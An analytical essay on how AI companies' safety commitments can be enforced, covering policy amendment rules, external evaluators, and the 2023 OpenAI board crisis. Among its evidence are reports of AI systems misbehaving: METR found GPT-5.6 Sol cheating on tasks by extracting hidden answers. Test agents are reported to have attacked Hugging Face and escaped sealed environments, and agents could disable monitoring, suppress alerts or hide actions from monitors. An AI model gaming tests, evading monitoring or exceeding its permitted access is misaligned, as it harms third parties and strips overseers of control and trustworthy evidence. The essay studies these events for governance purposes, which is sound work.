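A company can keep its rules flexible without letting management change them alone. Both the first version of Anthropic's safety policy and the July 2026 revision require the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust does not have to consent. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

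The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over changes to the policy itself. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from its rivals' models, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. But the board could delete that requirement after merely consulting the trust. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, though perhaps not before the model is released.

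A stronger rule would let the company tighten its safeguards at once but require an outsider's consent, published reasons and a waiting period before it could loosen them. Suppose a model fails a safety test in March and the company wants to release it in April. With a 180-day waiting period, the company could not loosen its safeguards in time. The outsider could waive the wait if the evidence showed the test was faulty.

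An outsider would probably have accepted Anthropic's 2024 change to its testing schedule without much argument. In February 2026, Anthropic would have had to explain why the existing exception for careless rivals was not enough. The outsider might have let Anthropic drop a security standard that no company could meet, but made it keep the duty to pause when nobody could tell how careful its rivals were.

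The company and the outsider may disagree about whether a change loosens the rules. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each danger threshold, because, it said, fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The new requirement could be stricter or more lenient, depending on who judges the argument, so the outsider should decide whether a change of this kind needs its consent. The consent requirement should be in the company's charter or in a contract with the outsider, so that the board cannot delete it alone.

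## Whether outsiders can detect a breach and will act on it

An outsider's right to collect a bond or go to court does little if nobody notices the breach, or if those who notice do nothing. The compliance condition puts all of this into p, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. It helps to split p into three chances, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

p = chance of detection × chance that someone then acts × chance that the action succeeds

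Suppose the three chances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Then p is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12, so about seven in eight breaches go unpunished, even though none of the three chances is very low. In the earlier example of a forfeitable bond, a company gained $1.97 billion by skipping a 60-day halt, and the bond had to be $7.3 billion when p was 0.3. With p at 0.12, the bond would have to exceed $18.2 billion, about 30% of the company's annual revenue.

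Perfect detection alone would raise p only to 0.2. A measure that helps at several stages would raise it more. If the company has to hand over its test results, for example, outsiders will spot more breaches, feel surer about acting and have stronger evidence in court. If the chances of detection, action and success in court rose to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, p would be about 0.34.

Naming several outsiders also makes it more likely that at least one will act. If three outsiders each had an independent 0.4 chance of acting, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. In practice the gain would be smaller, because each may wait for another to pay the lawyers, and weak evidence would discourage all three.

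### What counts as a breach

Outsiders can detect a breach only if the commitment specifies a trigger. As the trigger, founders can choose an action by the company, a measurement that passes a set level, or a decision by a named panel.

#### Plain acts

Anyone can tell whether a company has published a model's weights or released a safety report by the promised date, so triggers based on these events leave little to dispute. But much of the danger may arise before the company does anything in public.

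When OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A promise to delay the release of a dangerous model would not have covered the attack, because it happened during testing.

Founders can add internal acts to the list, such as giving experimental agents internet access, but outsiders then depend on what the company records and shares. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition, the public knew of about a third at most. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and an incident does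 not necessarily break a safety commitment.

The company's own records may also have gaps. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted that OpenAI had found agents in internal use that could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

#### Measured thresholds

A number depends on how someone scores the test, even if it looks more objective than a phrase such as "serious risk". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person would need.

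In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, which is its normal practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

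If OpenAI had promised to hold back any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, it could have released this one under METR's usual scoring but not under either alternative. A successor who wanted to release it would only need to argue for the usual scoring.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement based partly on OpenAI's own figures, and founders choose a numerical threshold largely to avoid such judgements.

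Better drafting would solve part of the problem. The commitment could state in advance how cheating will be treated and what happens when a result is uncertain. Under METR's usual scoring, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. If the threshold were 30 hours, a rule based on the best estimate would allow the release, while a rule based on the top of the interval would block it. The stricter rule gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, since an uncertain result counts against it. It would also delay some harmless models because they are hard to measure.

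Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR considers 270 hours far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, so a threshold set there would mean little. The commitment therefore needs someone outside management who can choose a replacement test.

A clean result may also mislead. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection.

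#### A named panel

When no single measurement will settle a question, the parties can name people to decide it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for artificial general intelligence (AGI). For years their agreement had included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition of AGI changed. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in December 2024 that a later agreement instead required systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

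In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, so neither could sensibly have decided alone.

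The panel could rule only after OpenAI declared AGI. This was a minor limitation, because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration. A company that has broken a safety commitment has no such reason to come forward, so outsiders would need the right to bring a case to the panel. The panel would also need access to the evidence and a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the release should stay on hold, because otherwise the company could win by supplying documents slowly.

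According to Willison, OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison and The Verge both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies, but neither company has said so explicitly.

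If they are right, the panel lasted six months and apparently never decided anything. It existed to settle a commercial dispute between two companies, which could drop it once both preferred a fixed date. A safety panel would be just as easy to drop unless abolishing it required the consent of someone who wanted the commitment kept.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit outside evaluators, who were supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. This would go far beyond the usual arrangement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR reported that this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore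 advised readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The two companies have since carried out their pledges on different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described Anthropic's terms in October. OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table also includes a trial that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, ran at OpenAI in the summer.

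| Evaluator and company | What it may see | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, for six people, at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto; it may publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
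| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, for two people over three weeks | A broad summary; they could not disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
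| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing on results from models that OpenAI uses only internally |

#### What they may see

Talking to staff is often the quickest way to learn of a breach, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, so an employee who has seen a broken promise might well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind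 of work.

OpenAI also approves individual members of many of the research teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so its verdict warrants some caution, but the restrictions themselves are largely on record.

Companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. This worry is a good reason to keep model architecture off limits to evaluators, but a weaker reason to restrict which employees they may talk to.

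Access may also achieve little without enough time. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. In the summer trial, which was longer and more narrowly focused, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

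#### Whether they check the promise

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model without learning whether the company has kept its safety commitments. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, while METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four pilots examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A model could do well in all four, and OpenAI could still release it without an assessment it had promised.

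Anthropic's terms are more promising here because they let METR publish findings on the company's practices as well as on risks and incidents. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report within three months. Such a review can show whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but it would not by itself delay a model.

#### Power and independence

None of the terms that Reuters and Mowshowitz describe would let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. The companies also choose their evaluators, and OpenAI's pilots end after a few weeks or months unless both sides agree to continue. An evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to be tactful. Because management can withdraw their access, embedded evaluators are not fully outsiders, even if their staff are independent.

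Money can also compromise outside evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business is one of its evaluators, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR can more easily risk offending Anthropic. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it would probably survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, though it would lose access.

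Embedded evaluators therefore make a breach more likely to be detected, but leave it to others to act. Founders could arrange by contract for a finding that the company had broken its commitment to go straight to the arbitrators who control a bond, or to a guardian who can withhold consent to a release. Ending an evaluator's access early could also be a convenient trigger, because it is unambiguous and the evaluator would notice it at once.

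### Promises without an enforcer

The White House commitments of 2023 give some idea of what companies do when nobody is assigned to check on them. Sixteen companies eventually signed, promising among other things to test their models, protect the weights and report on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

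The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.

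These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a company that kept every promise but left no public evidence would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some companies also had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Conversely, a company could earn a point for one helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the same commitment. The scores therefore don't measure how often companies broke their word. They do show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, a careful outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on how they have met their commitments, for example after six months.

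A legal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it, either. Stockholders seem rarely to have used their right to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, although Delaware has allowed such companies since 2013. Directors may have behaved well, but it could equally be that stockholders seldom hear of a breach, or that they don't sue because they expect to lose under such a lenient standard. Many of these companies are small and privately owned, so their record may be a poor guide to what would happen at a listed AI company with thousands of stockholders.

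### The Hershey sale

Outsiders sometimes act quickly and win. In July 2002, the Hershey Trust announced that it was considering selling the chocolate company. The trust existed to support a school for needy children, and its trustees wanted to diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the local community. He obtained a court order against it in September, and the trustees soon dropped the plan.

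All three chances were high in this case because the trustees had announced their plan, Fisher had clear authority over charities, and he needed only a temporary order to disrupt the sale.

He may not have protected the trust's mission, however. In a 2008 study, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff compared Hershey's share price with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. The announcement raised the price by more than 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion. The trust's share of that loss was roughly $850 million, which could have helped the children it was supposed to serve.

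The estimate leaves out whatever the town of Hershey gained by keeping its main employer, so it doesn't establish whether Fisher was right to intervene, but it suggests that he served local voters better than he served the school. An official with a strong motive to act may enforce something other than the stated mission. An attorney general might intervene sooner if an AI company planned to close a large office than if it planned to skip a safety test, because the people who would lose their jobs can tell that the closure would hurt them.

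### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of AI agents during tests in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. Several outsiders had the power to respond, and the public knows much more about some of their responses than about others.

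#### The attorneys general

California's response is the best documented. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua. The lawsuit came nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is fairly quick for a case this complex but much too slow to prevent a release.

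Until a court rules, the lawsuit provides little evidence about the chance of success, and because it relies on general state laws, it will not directly test the 2025 memorandum. The attack was unusually easy to detect because it had a victim outside the company and OpenAI admitted it. If a company quietly skipped an internal safety review, there would be no such victim to complain.

Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in its report on the California lawsuit. She may have questioned the company privately, as attorneys general often do before deciding whether to sue, so the omission is not evidence that she did nothing.

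#### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had the most direct power, because it can halt a release. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. In the remarks the AP reported, he did not attribute any of these steps to the committee.

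The committee may have been behind some of them, since it works mainly through private requests that leave little public record. But outsiders can't confirm this, so they can't give it credit. Meanwhile, California is suing both OpenAI and the Foundation that is supposed to supervise the company's safety.

#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees could have asked the company for its records of the incidents and pressed the directors they had elected for changes in how it runs its tests. Tom's Guide reports that METR is investigating the incidents, but the article does not mention any response by the trustees. They may have acted in private, as OpenAI's committee may have.

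In one documented omission, the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, so it went the whole summer without its board majority. This would have made it harder for the trust to force a change on an unwilling management.

Founders could make such bodies easier to judge by requiring them to publish a short account after every serious incident. For example, the committee or the trust would have to report within 90 days what it had asked management to do, whether management agreed, and which votes it had taken. If it had done nothing, it would have to say so. It could leave out technical details that might help an attacker.

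## Whether staff, investors and partners can undo the arrangement

An outsider who detects a breach and wants to act may find that the right to act has gone, or that using it would wreck the company. The compliance condition puts this risk into *s*, the chance that the arrangement is still in force when someone needs it. A valid right can lose its force in at least five ways:

- The company amends the documents that create the right.
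- New people take over the right, as happened when Ben & Jerry's new owner imposed term limits on its directors.
- The company gives up the legal form on which the right depends.
- Funders or suppliers threaten to withhold money or computing power until the holder of the right gives way.
- Staff, technology or the whole business move to a company that never made the promise.

Suppose each of the five routes has a 3% chance each year of defeating the arrangement, independently of the others. After five years, *s* is 0.97²⁵, or about 0.47. In the earlier example of a $2 billion early release and a $10 billion penalty, the successor kept the promise only if *s* was above two-thirds. Founders would have to close three routes to raise *s* above that level. In practice, closing routes would help less than this, because a successor who finds one closed will try another.

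### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as guardians can have. It fully controlled the business, chose its own members and had no duty to make a profit for investors. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

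On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. The board also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president, according to Fan and Nguyen. He resigned the same day.

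By Saturday, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the press was reporting that the board might agree. Senior managers were also negotiating with the board. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

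On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman had been the only way to defend OpenAI's mission.

By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research group. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

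Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman had no seat at first but regained one in March 2024. Microsoft won the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

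The nonprofit had the same legal control on Wednesday as on the previous Friday, but different people exercised it. The old directors gave way without anyone amending a document or winning a lawsuit, because they might otherwise have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave the public and the staff a vague reason with no examples, surprised their largest investor, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The employees who signed the letter accused them of incompetence. With its evidence prepared and a permanent successor ready, the board might have kept more of the staff on its side.

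It is also unclear how far safety motivated the directors. Fried and Reiter cite reports that the directors thought Altman was bringing products to market too quickly and too secretively, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal dislike may have contributed. Toner later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

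The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024, after most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

The third explanation is money. Employees held valuable shares, and investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero. These explanations are compatible, since people with a lot to lose will be less patient with a board that won't explain itself.

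The crisis is strong evidence that a united staff with somewhere else to go can defeat a board with full legal control. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if guardians held back a model that had failed a safety test, because a delay of a few weeks threatens employees less than the loss of their chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee has since obtained delays without a revolt. Some employees might also support the guardians, but those employees may leave. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

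During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told Time in 2024 that he had assured them it could not. One of his reasons was that even the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. This would reassure an investor more than someone relying on the safety commitment, because the arrangement is more stable partly due to limits on what those directors can do.

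### Employees who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the staff's revolt mainly to how OpenAI paid them. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from Hart and fellow economist Luigi Zingales, who used it for listed companies' tendency to abandon social commitments.

In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company at a high price and run it less responsibly. Many stockholders would prefer the company to stay as it is. But each owns so few shares that selling them hardly affects the outcome, so none feels responsible and most sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and drop the expensive commitments themselves. The usual remedy, which OpenAI and Anthropic adopted, is to take power away from stockholders.

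According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, this remedy left out the people who could do the most damage. Employees on an ordinary salary tend to prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Employees who own shares can gain a lot if it succeeds. AI researchers also have little reason to fear unemployment, since rivals are eager to hire them. Researchers with shares therefore want much the same things as investors, but have more power to get what they want because the company cannot operate without them. *Amoral Drift* calls such people "superstakeholders" and includes Microsoft, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power as well as money.

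Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and at $80 billion in a sale of employees' shares that closed in February 2024. Ignoring the effect of new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the first price was worth about $2.8 million at the second. Employees had rarely been able to sell their shares, and during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy them.

The theory fits these events, but the chapter says its account of them is speculative. The signatures don't show why employees signed. Some may have been loyal to Altman or thought his return was best for the mission, and few would have wanted to be among the 70 or so who had not signed. Still, it is worrying that almost nobody with influence over the company stood to gain financially from supporting the board.

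A stock market listing could reduce the pressure, because employees who have sold some of their shares have less money at stake in the next release. But new employees will receive shares at the current price and will be able to see every day how much a delay has cost them.

### Funders and suppliers

Guardians may give in to a funder even if they care only about the public. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) shows this with a start-up that is running out of cash. Its guardians could add a safety feature that would raise the product's value to society by 10 points. An investor who does not care about that value threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately. Without the funding, the company would close, an outcome worth 0.

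| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What guardians do if left alone | What they do under pressure | Loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | Do not release (0) | Let the company close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

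In the last row, the guardians give in because a product worth 5 is better than no product. They are doing the best they can for the public with the choices they have, though an observer might call them weak or corrupt. The loss is greatest when the product is already useful, because the guardians then have the most to lose by refusing.

The example depends on the investor's threat being credible. An investor that closes the company loses its own stake, and the company can look for money elsewhere. Weiss notes that this may be hard, because other investors will wonder why the existing ones refused. Venture capital firms usually pay in stages partly to keep this leverage over management. Large technology companies may have more leverage. They often invest to gain early access to technology or to sell computing services, so a fall in the value of their stake may matter less to them.

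A company that supplies computing power has leverage even without a vote. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its server access. Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but either could put pressure on it through a supply contract or an offer of further investment. Anthropic can play one supplier off against the other, which OpenAI could not easily do in 2023.

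Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, go further and argue that companies combining profit with a public mission are structurally flawed and lack any enforceable accountability. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they say that directors appointed to serve the public interest usually have neither stockholders' support nor financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic". The events of November 2023 support the point about leverage, but "symbolic" is too strong for a board that dismissed its chief executive and nearly destroyed the company.

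### When the owner or the legal form changes

DeepMind's founders secured the promise of an ethics board before they sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that a signed agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Google never publicly said who was on the board.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then DeepMind had made large losses, and Google had written off a loan to DeepMind of about £1.1 billion. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories.

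The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it. But the founders clearly lost bargaining power with the sale, because they could no longer refuse to sell. They now worked for Google and depended on its money, and their main remaining threat was to leave. No outsider is known to have had a right to enforce the promise for them.

A company can also give up its legal status as a benefit corporation without changing owners. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, as Weiss mentions. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed the company had given up that status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change didn't become widely known for more than a year.

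The direct loss was probably small because the balancing duty is so loose, but the change shows how easily a company can drop that duty. Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has needed only an ordinary majority of the voting shares to do so, unless its charter requires more. xAI had never been a charity, so attorneys general did not have the leverage over it that they had over OpenAI.

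A buyer can even hire away a company's staff and license its technology without changing the company's legal form. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, but its duties did not bind Microsoft or the people who had left.

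### Possible defences

#### An outsider's consent to amendments

Founders who require a safety charity's consent to amendments should also require it for mergers, changes to the guardians' terms, and changes of legal form like xAI's. A requirement to publish each request for consent would stop the company from making such a change quietly.

The charity might demand favours in return for its consent, and waiting for that consent delays the company. An arbitrator could overrule unreasonable refusals, but that would give a successor determined to undo the arrangement a second chance to do so.

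Requiring the charity's consent does little against threats to leave or withhold money, because the charity can come under the same pressure as the guardians. OpenAI's directors could have refused to give up their seats in 2023, but they agreed to within five days. A charity that isn't responsible for keeping the business alive might hold out longer. It would also have less reason to worry about closing a company with valuable products.

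#### Staggered terms

Suppose five guardians serve five-year terms and one term ends each year. Someone who controls every new appointment must wait for three vacancies to gain a majority, by which time a dispute about a particular model will be long over.

Staggered terms would not have kept OpenAI's board in place, because its directors resigned. Founders would also need an independent body to fill any seat that becomes vacant early. Employees would then gain less by forcing guardians out, since they could not negotiate over the replacements. Employees could still quit, and funders could still refuse to pay. The drawback, as with longer terms for Anthropic's trustees, is that a bad appointment is hard to correct.

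#### Pay that does not penalise a halt

If employees own $20 billion of a company's shares and a six-month halt lowers the price by 20%, they lose $4 billion on paper. The company could promise to buy up to $2 billion of their shares during any halt, at the average price over the 90 days before it began. If it bought the full amount, it would pay about $400 million more than the shares were then worth. Employees who had been counting on selling shares to buy a house would have less reason to fight the guardians.

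Other stockholders would bear that cost, and employees would have an incentive to sell as many shares as the company would buy. The promise also has to bind the company in advance, because managers who opposed the halt could otherwise refuse to pay.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees extra shares if the company meets safety goals. One difficulty is that whoever measures safety then controls everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee rather than the board. Another is that these awards usually run for three years, but some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few recruits would accept a job that paid them decades later.

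A company could instead pay more in cash and less in shares, if it can afford to. But Weiss warns that limiting employees' possible gains makes it harder to compete for the best people. California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so a company there cannot rely on them to keep its staff during a halt. Even employees who lose nothing from a halt may leave for a better offer or follow a chief executive they admire.

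#### Funding without repeated negotiation

Guardians can resist a funder for longer if the company already has cash in reserve. Suppose a company would lose $2 billion a month during a halt. A six-month reserve would be $12 billion, and holding it would cost $480 million a year at the 4% net annual cost used in the earlier bond example. In the last row of Weiss's table, such a reserve could give the guardians time to add the safety feature and release a product worth 15 instead of 5.

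The reserve has to be in an account that management can use only during a halt, or a successor could spend it on something else before then. Contracts for computing power should run longer than the longest likely halt and forbid the supplier from suspending service because of a halt.

Investors would dislike paying in advance, because paying in stages also lets them stop funding managers who are wasting their money. Tallarita doubts that investors will provide the huge sums AI companies need unless they get control rights in return. Investors who did agree to pay in advance would probably want their shares at a lower price.

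*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes two kinds of debt that might attract more sympathetic funders. The first is forgiven if the company meets its social goals. The second pays low interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. Either could raise cash to pay employees and suppliers who would otherwise demand shares. But few investors would accept such terms, and an AI company needs far more money than they are likely to have. A cash reserve also runs out eventually, and it doesn't stop employees from leaving in the meantime.

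#### Rights that follow the assets

A landowner in the United States can give a charity a permanent right to prevent building on the land, and that right binds later owners. American courts have been much less willing to let promises bind later owners of other kinds of property. An AI company would therefore probably need a contract that forbids it to sell or license its model weights unless the recipient first accepts the same safety commitment. The safety charity should also sign that contract.

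For stronger protection, the company could transfer its rights in the weights to the charity and take back a licence that it cannot pass on without the charity's consent. If a successor sold the business, the buyer would need that consent to use the model. Lenders would then be less willing to accept the weights as security for a loan, and a buyer would pay less for the company. A careless charity might also block a sale to a safer owner.

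The rights that enforce a safety commitment have to exist before the company makes other promises about its technology. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that Microsoft already had the rights it needed to continue OpenAI's work. A later restriction on OpenAI could not have taken Microsoft's rights away.

A restriction on a model's weights cannot cover what researchers know. AI models go out of date quickly, so a team that leaves together may need the old weights less than it needs an employer with enough computing power to train new models.
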